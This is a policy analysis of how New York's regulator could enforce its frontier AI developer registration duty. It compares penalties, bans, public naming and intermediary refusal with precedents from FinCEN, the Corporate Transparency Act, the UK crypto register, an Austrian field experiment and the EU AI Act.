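A court order to file stops a continuing refusal without harming users. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it for each day it fails to comply. In April 2022 a New York judge held Donald Trump in contempt for not producing documents that the state's Attorney General had subpoenaed, and fined him $10,000 a day. The total had reached $110,000 when the fines stopped. The daily fine was ten times DIGIT's, and a judge could set a higher one for a richer defendant. The Attorney General would plausibly seek such an order against a developer that ignored DIGIT's letters, but the *Wynn* case suggests she might not get one if the developer had already stopped its work.

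New York's act already bans large frontier developers from operating without a current statement, but it does not expressly let DIGIT shut down a service. The state would have to persuade a judge to stop a developer from operating. DIGIT is weaker in this respect than the rest of its department, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as a leader in cybersecurity enforcement for almost a decade. Banks and cryptocurrency companies need the department's licences and can't risk losing them.

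A ban would stop sales and use of the developer's models in the state, which could seriously harm their users. A hospital that had built its record-keeping on one of the models might have no replacement ready. But the developer could end the ban by filing a short form, so users need not lose the service for long. This makes the threat of a ban more credible than if the ban could take months to lift.

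Brazil used a ban this way in August 2024, when a Supreme Court judge suspended the social network X, which had about 20 million users there, after it failed to name a legal representative in the country. X appointed one and paid its fines, and service resumed after 39 days. The dispute was also about X's refusal to block certain accounts, so it would probably have been shorter if the missing representative had been the only issue. A New York judge would likely be more cautious and give a developer a final deadline before ordering a ban.

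A ban is less effective against a developer that has released its model openly, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them. It would also have little effect on a developer that trains in New York but has no customers there and can move its training to another state.

### Restricting or withdrawing one model

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict access to models as well as fine their providers. Restricting access to one model stops its distribution but leaves the provider's other models on sale. Customers who built products on the restricted model would have to switch to another and test their products again.

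Governments have shown they will act against popular models. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT for Italian users for about four weeks in spring 2023, and the US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 lasted nearly three weeks. But Italy acted over privacy and child protection, and neither case was about a failure to notify.

The Commission is unlikely to withdraw a model only because its provider did not notify, and it is unclear whether Article 93 would allow that. It could more plausibly restrict an unnotified model after an evaluation found a serious risk. It could bar the provider from taking new customers but let existing ones keep their access, which would limit the harm to users. For a fast-growing provider, losing new customers for a month might cost more than a typical fine.

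### Public naming

Public naming puts pressure on companies that care what customers, investors or employees think, without harming users. New York's list of registered developers already applies some of this pressure, but readers can't tell whether a company missing from the list was required to register.

DIGIT could remove that doubt by publishing its penalty decisions. It should publish them only after the hearing, because a false accusation could damage a start-up that has no duty to register. A regulator would readily use publication as a sanction, since it costs little and needs no court. Publication would have little effect on an investment firm that trains models only for its own trading, because the firm has no AI customers to lose.

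### Liability of named officers

Making individual managers liable deals directly with the problem that shareholders pay the company's fines. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, directors commit an offence if their company files its accounts late, unless they took all reasonable steps to file on time. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering Ofcom's requests for information. If the company does not answer, that manager can be prosecuted for failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent this.

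Section 1428 requires a developer to name three contacts but does not make them liable for the filing. If New York added personal liability, it should fall on an executive with authority over the filing, since a company could otherwise name a junior employee to take the blame. Personal liability would not interrupt any service. Regulators would probably impose it rarely and would struggle to enforce it against managers abroad. But an executive who is personally liable is more likely to check that the company has filed.

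### Refusal by intermediaries

A law can also require other companies to refuse business to an unregistered developer. China does this through app stores. In August 2023 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told app operators to file with the government and barred stores from carrying apps that had not filed. Apple began asking developers for a filing number that autumn, and existing apps had until March 2024 to file. The method costs the regulator little because the stores do the checking, and an app without a number does not reach most customers.

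The rule would work less well for a register of frontier developers. An app store in China only has to look for a filing number, because nearly every app there needs one. But nearly all the AI companies missing from New York's register have no duty to join it. A store or cloud company could not tell which companies were over the thresholds without knowing their training compute and their affiliates' revenue.

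Companies that face penalties for serving the wrong customers may also turn away lawful ones. In 2005, American bank regulators and the Treasury's financial crimes bureau told banks to check that money transmitters had registered with the federal government where required. Many banks closed transmitters' accounts rather than monitor them, which left some lawful transmitters without a bank. A cloud company might likewise drop small AI laboratories to avoid investigating them.

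Refusal of service by intermediaries would be most useful against a foreign developer with no office or money in New York. Courts in many countries will not collect foreign penalties, so such a company could ignore a fine. It would find it harder to ignore the loss of its app store listing, its payment processor and the cloud marketplace where businesses buy access to its model. The large American laboratories depend less on intermediaries, because many of them sell through their own websites, and Google runs both an app store and a cloud business.

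New York would need new legislation to create such a rule. The safest version would require intermediaries to act only after DIGIT had held a hearing and sent them a notice naming the unregistered company. Intermediaries would then not have to judge which companies were covered, and a delay of, say, 30 days before the notice took effect would give users time to move to another service.

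## How newly regulated companies are brought into compliance

Companies miss a new filing because they don't know about the duty, can't meet it, or don't want to, and each cause needs a different response. A higher penalty has no effect on a company that has never heard of the register, and little effect on one that can't reconstruct its training compute.

| Cause | Example | What helps | What is wasted |
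|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | A small foreign laboratory whose parent has just passed $500 million in revenue | A letter, plain guidance | Higher penalties it has never heard of |
| Not being able | A developer with no record of the compute behind its synthetic data | A transition period, acceptance of honest estimates | Reminders |
| Not wanting | A trading firm that wants to keep its model secret | Penalties, court orders | More guidance |

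In *The "Criminology of the Corporation" and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies* (1984), Robert Kagan and John Scholz divided companies unwilling to comply into those that break a rule when doing so is profitable and those that object to it on principle. The difference matters for AI developers because a developer that thinks New York's register is unconstitutional may still file under protest while it sues.

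The regulator can see that a company has not registered, but it usually has to contact the company to learn why.

### Starting with persuasion

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposes that a regulator begin with persuasion and escalate only when a company fails to cooperate. It arranges the regulator's options in a pyramid. Most cases end at the wide base, with advice. The next levels are warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties, and the top is suspending or revoking the company's licence. The regulator moves back down the pyramid when the company starts cooperating.

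They argue that punishing well-meaning companies immediately makes them resentful and legalistic, which takes up the regulator's staff time. But persuasion works only if the company knows that harsher measures will follow if it doesn't comply. Scholz had modelled this as a repeated game. In a single encounter, the company does best by evading and the regulator does best by being strict. If they expect to keep dealing with each other, both can do better when the regulator is flexible until the company evades, strict in the next round, and flexible again once the company complies.

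That logic applies less well to a form due every two years than to a factory inspected often. New York's quarterly risk summaries keep registered developers in regular contact with DIGIT, but a company that has never registered does not send them.

Critics object that starting with persuasion invites delay, but the regulator can send polite letters and still charge for each day a company is late. Suppose DIGIT sends three letters 30 days apart and forgives anyone who files before a hearing. A company could then operate unregistered for 90 days without paying anything, and would do best to wait for the last letter. If the daily penalty kept running, the same wait would cost $90,000.

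Officials who negotiate repeatedly with a few companies may also be captured, coming to see problems as those companies do. Ayres and Braithwaite would give public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and the power to act if the regulator doesn't. New York makes its list of registered developers public, but its act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, according to National Law Review. Capture is less of a threat to a register than to safety evaluations, because outsiders can see whether a well-known developer is on the list.

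### American money services businesses

In 1994 Congress required many money services businesses, such as cheque cashers, currency dealers and money transmitters, to register with the Treasury. Its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued the rules in 1999 and gave existing businesses until the end of 2001 to register. FinCEN hired a public relations firm and ran a publicity campaign that included media for particular ethnic communities.

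The register grew for years after the deadline. The first two figures below come from *Major Challenges Faced by FinCEN* (2005), an audit by the Treasury's Office of Inspector General (OIG). The others come from Civic Research Institute's *Money Laundering, Terrorism and Financial Institutions* (2006) and a later OIG audit, *FinCEN Continues to Face Challenges with Money Services Businesses* (2015).

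| Date | Businesses registered |
|---|---|
| January 2004 | 16,142 |
| January 2005 | About 22,000 |
| April 2006 | 24,009 |
| August 2013 | About 35,000 |

Nobody knew how many businesses should have registered. A 1997 study counted about 122,000 business locations, a consultant in 2000 estimated around 100,000, and an official at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, suggested about 160,000. These figures can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because many of the businesses were agents of larger companies such as Western Union and had no duty to register. FinCEN was still trying to measure the industry through KPMG's *2005 MSB Industry Survey Study* (2005).

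The IRS checked nearly 9,500 businesses in 2003 and found that 2,340 of them, about a quarter, should have registered and had not. It had picked businesses that looked risky, so the rate among all businesses was probably lower.

Officials disagreed about the cause. FinCEN told Treasury OIG that businesses mainly wanted to avoid any government regulation. IRS staff said some businesses had misunderstood or abused the exemption for agents, and law enforcement officials pointed to language barriers and grocers who cashed cheques as a sideline.

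A later outreach campaign suggests that few of the businesses officials reached refused to cooperate. Between August and December 2007, the IRS tried to contact 1,059 businesses that might be unregistered, based on banks' reports, and failed to reach 371. Of the 688 it reached, 387 (56 per cent) had no duty to register. Another 238 (35 per cent) were already registered or registered after the contact, but the count doesn't separate the two groups. The remaining 63 (9 per cent) were put forward for possible examination after refusing to talk or to register. The most resistant businesses may have been among the 371 the IRS couldn't reach.

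FinCEN tried to persuade businesses to register, but for more than three years it took no enforcement action against those that failed to, though it could seek $5,000 a day from each. Officials feared driving businesses underground, and the few referrals they received lacked evidence. Treasury OIG cites an earlier audit in which IRS examiners said they saw no point in referring cases because FinCEN did not pursue penalties. Each agency's inaction therefore discouraged the other from acting. Treasury OIG found no enforcement actions of any kind against these businesses in 2012 and 2013, then nine between 2014 and June 2015.

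The register was unreliable. One small grocery store was listed as having more than 54,000 branches, and FinCEN said it lacked the resources to check the information businesses entered.

DIGIT has an easier task than finding tens of thousands of corner shops, and its registrants can afford lawyers. But New York leaves "control" undefined, which could cause the same kind of confusion as the exemption for agents. Some banks told exempt customers to register, which shows that unclear rules can add companies that don't belong on a register as well as leave out those that do. To avoid repeating the failed referrals, DIGIT and the Attorney General need to agree early about what evidence a referral should contain.

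### The Corporate Transparency Act

FinCEN's next large register collected information much like that in New York's disclosure statement. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most companies in the United States had to report who owned or controlled them. Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) gives 1 January 2025 as the deadline for companies that existed before 2024. Before the law took effect, FinCEN extended the deadline for companies formed during 2024 from 30 to 90 days after their creation (National Law Review's *Latest on the CTA*).

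Companies did not file steadily over the long transition period. FinCEN had received 6.5 million reports by November 2024, according to The Tax Adviser's *BOI update*. PYMNTS's *30% of Small Businesses Have Filed Beneficial Ownership Information Reports* puts the total in early December at about 9.5 million, out of 32.6 million companies required to file. Reports were arriving at a million a week, but meeting the deadline would have taken more than five times that pace. DLA Piper's *'Tis the season and past time for a ho-ho-hum approach* (2024) also described trouble with the filing website.

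Wolters Kluwer (2024), which sells filing services, asked 4,427 businesses at a webinar that November about their filing plans. Of these, 37 per cent were waiting until nearer the end of the year, 32 per cent weren't sure they had to file, 12 per cent lacked the resources and 9 per cent thought the law didn't apply to them. People who attend a compliance webinar are more diligent than most, so the poll probably understates how many businesses don't know about the duty and how many refuse to comply. It shows that many companies put off a duty they know about, and a longer transition period would only let them delay further.

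On 3 December 2024 a federal judge in Texas suspended the law nationwide. Companies still filed nearly 4.5 million reports by 16 January, including about 800,000 from 2 January onwards, according to CFO Brew's *While courts weigh in, some businesses file beneficial ownership voluntarily* (2025). Not all of these filings were purely voluntary, because an appeals court revived the duty between 23 and 26 December. Together with the early December total, they bring the number of reports to roughly 14 million, or 43 per cent of the companies covered.

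The Supreme Court lifted the Texas order on 23 January 2025. A second court order was lifted in February, and FinCEN then set a new deadline of 21 March. On 2 March the Treasury said it would not enforce the law against American citizens or domestic companies, and on 21 March FinCEN exempted those companies by rule. FinCEN officials expected about 12,000 more reports a year from foreign companies, according to Treasury OIG's *Summary of BOI Comments and Complaints* (2026).

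Domestic companies that had waited therefore never had to file, while those that had complied early had spent money unnecessarily. An AI developer that expects Congress or the courts to remove New York's register could likewise decide to wait. Waiting is riskier in New York, though, because the statute itself imposes the duty and DIGIT has no express power to exempt a whole class of developers. Filing also costs a developer very little compared with its revenue. The crowded website is the least relevant part of this record, since New York expects a handful of statements rather than 32 million.

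### British cryptoasset firms

Britain required cryptoasset firms to satisfy a regulator before they could join its register. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began supervising the firms' controls against money laundering in January 2020, and firms already in business had a year to register. The FCA could refuse those whose controls or managers were unsuitable, so the register was a licence under this report's definitions.

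The FCA could not decide all the applications in time, so in December 2020 it created temporary registration, which let existing firms that had applied before 16 December keep trading while they waited. It was due to end on 9 July 2021, but the FCA extended it to 31 March 2022, and then again for about a dozen firms.

By January 2023 the FCA had registered 41 firms from 265 applications, a success rate of 15 per cent. Another 195 applications had ended in withdrawal or refusal, and the FCA had rejected 29 as incomplete. Many of the unsuccessful applicants lacked adequate controls. Guidance might have helped them build these controls, though some applicants probably never intended to.

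Firms also traded without registering. In June 2021 Mark Steward, the FCA's head of enforcement, said the agency knew of 111 such firms. The first prison sentence came in February 2025, when a court gave Olumide Osunkoya four years for offences that included running a network of cryptocurrency cash machines. It came more than three years after the FCA refused to register his company in 2021, even though he had carried on after that refusal and could hardly claim not to know about the duty.

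The low success rate doesn't predict how AI developers will fare, because DIGIT doesn't have to approve their safety controls before they register. Temporary registration would still be useful when a developer files on time but DIGIT questions one detail, such as an indirect owner. DIGIT could treat the company as provisionally registered while it corrects the detail. The daily penalty would not grow during an honest dispute, and the public list could mark the registration as provisional so that nobody mistook it for approval.

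### The Austrian letters

None of these records shows how much difference a letter makes, because none compares similar businesses that did and did not receive one. An Austrian experiment made this comparison with households. In 2005, Austrians with a television or radio had to register and pay a fee of between €206 and €263 a year. The agency that collected the fee compared residence records with its register, much as a regulator might compare a list of likely AI developers with a list of companies that have filed.

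Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler (2013), in *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field*, worked with the agency to study 50,498 people it suspected of not paying. They randomly chose 2,586 to receive no letter and divided the rest among six versions. Each version explained the duty, asked for an answer within 14 days and enclosed a registration form with a prepaid envelope. One was the agency's standard letter. The others added:

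- a threat that an inspector would contact people who did not answer, with possible legal consequences and costs;
- the information that 94 per cent of households had registered;
- an appeal to fairness;
- the threat together with the information about other households; or
- the threat together with the appeal to fairness.

Within 50 days, 7.67 per cent of the people the agency wrote to had registered, compared with 0.81 per cent of those who received no letter. The letters therefore added almost seven percentage points. Including the threat added only about one more, for example raising registrations from 8.62 to 9.67 per cent among people whose letters were delivered. Neither the appeal to fairness nor the information about other households increased registrations overall.

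Even the standard letter came with a sheet warning of the maximum fine. Fellner and colleagues can't separate the effect of fear of detection from that of the reminder or the convenient form. They think fear of detection probably explains a large part of the response, because people in a separate survey thought detection more likely after reading any of the letters. More than a quarter of delivered letters led households to prove they were already paying, so the low response rate doesn't mean that over 90 per cent of offenders ignored the agency.

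The results support writing to every likely registrant and making it easy to reply. They also suggest that DIGIT's letters should focus on the deadline and the next step, and leave out appeals to responsibility. The size of the effect will be different for large developers, because a household can throw a letter away and hope that no inspector comes, whereas a large developer's lawyers know that the regulator has the company's name and will write again. If a company hides its training runs, the difficulty is finding out that it belongs on the mailing list.

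### Europe's year without fines

The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. The delay in fines helped companies that needed time, for example to reconstruct compute estimates or appoint a representative. The Commission encouraged providers to talk to the AI Office while still training a model. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, calls the Commission's approach in that period "very cooperative". This account is first-hand, but Mätzler's clients benefited from the approach.

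The Commission also supported a voluntary code of practice, which it published in July 2025. The code explains how providers can meet their duties on documentation, copyright and safety. The Commission said that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta publicly refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing or refusing to sign does not show whether a company has complied with the duty to notify, because the code covers Articles 53 and 55 and that duty falls under Article 52. Signatories must still send a notice. The Commission does not appear to have published how many notices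 it received during the year.

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mätzler reads them as a sign that it expected providers to have already checked whether their models posed systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Missing summaries of training data showed that some providers were not ready.

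A year without fines may also have made some missed notices impossible to punish. If the courts treat a missed notice as a single event, a provider that missed one due in September 2025 could argue that its breach was over before the Commission had any power to fine. A legislature that delays penalties can avoid this argument by requiring every company with an overdue notice to file again, or for the first time, on the day the penalties begin.

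### New York's seven weeks

Developers had nine months' notice of New York's duty to register, but they could file only after the portal opened on 10 November, 52 days before 1 January. That is enough time to complete a short form about names and owners, but it leaves less slack for a private company that must trace everyone who held 5 per cent of it in the past five years.

Infobae reports that the state chose the two stages to give companies time to adapt, but its article gives two different dates for when registration becomes compulsory, November and 1 January. A developer with a legal department can check the date in the act, but a small laboratory abroad might rely on such reports, so the state has good reason to write to it directly.

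The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register, but does not report whether either has registered. As of early December 2026, New York did not appear to have published any names, and no developer was publicly known to have refused to register. The deadline had not arrived, so an empty list would not be evidence for or against compliance.

DIGIT has shown some flexibility about other filings. According to National Law Review, developers may amend an incident report as they learn more. But DIGIT has discretion over whether to be lenient about a late disclosure statement.

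### A regulator's first year

In New York, DIGIT should begin in December by listing every developer that might have to register. The list should have perhaps 30 names, more than the eight or so companies DIGIT expects to register, and include large groups that own AI laboratories and foreign companies with customers in the state. Many of them will turn out to have no duty to register, as the IRS found in 2007, but with a list this short, each wrong name means only one unnecessary letter.

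DIGIT should then write to each company's chief lawyer before 1 January. The letter should give the deadline, the daily penalty and the date of DIGIT's next letter. It should include a short reply form on which the company can say either that it will register or which test for coverage it does not meet, such as compute, revenue or a connection with New York. A company may legally be able to ignore this first letter, but DIGIT will then know which companies to follow up with.

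Some companies will answer with a question, such as whether a 30 per cent investor controls them. DIGIT should reply in writing, ideally within 30 days, and be bound by its answer if the company has disclosed all the relevant facts. It should publish the answers without names so that other companies can use them. Publication will also make it harder for a developer in a later case to defend a contrary reading as reasonable.

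DIGIT could offer lenient terms until 31 March 2027 to companies that discover they have missed a duty. A company would owe no daily penalty if it filed a complete statement, explained the delay, paid its full assessment and had not hidden anything. For example, a developer that learned in late February that its affiliate's revenue counts, and filed on 1 March, would avoid $59,000 in penalties for being 59 days late. American merger authorities are similarly lenient towards a first inadvertent failure. The Attorney General should announce the same terms, because DIGIT's promise alone will not reassure a company that fears a suit for up to $1 million.

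The terms offered to companies that come forward should get worse the longer they wait. When the IRS invited Americans to disclose hidden foreign accounts, it set the main penalty at 20 per cent of the accounts' highest value in 2009, 25 per cent in 2011 and 27.5 per cent in 2012, so people gained nothing by waiting for the next offer. By 2018, about 56,000 taxpayers had come forward and paid $11.1 billion. The terms don't fully explain this response, because the government was also prosecuting account holders and pressing Swiss banks for names. DIGIT could likewise halve the penalty for companies that file in April and charge the full amount from May.

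This calendar should not apply to a company that refuses outright to comply. If a developer is plainly covered, sells its model in New York and has ignored two letters, DIGIT can send a notice of hearing in February and aim for a decision by the end of April. It should choose a case in which nobody seriously disputes the developer's compute or revenue. A start-up with a good-faith argument about control should get a written answer instead. FinCEN penalised nobody for more than three years, and IRS examiners came to see little point in referring cases to it.

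If every company on the list files or shows that it is exempt, DIGIT should spend the rest of the year looking for developers it left off the list, starting with foreign groups and companies that train models only for their own use.
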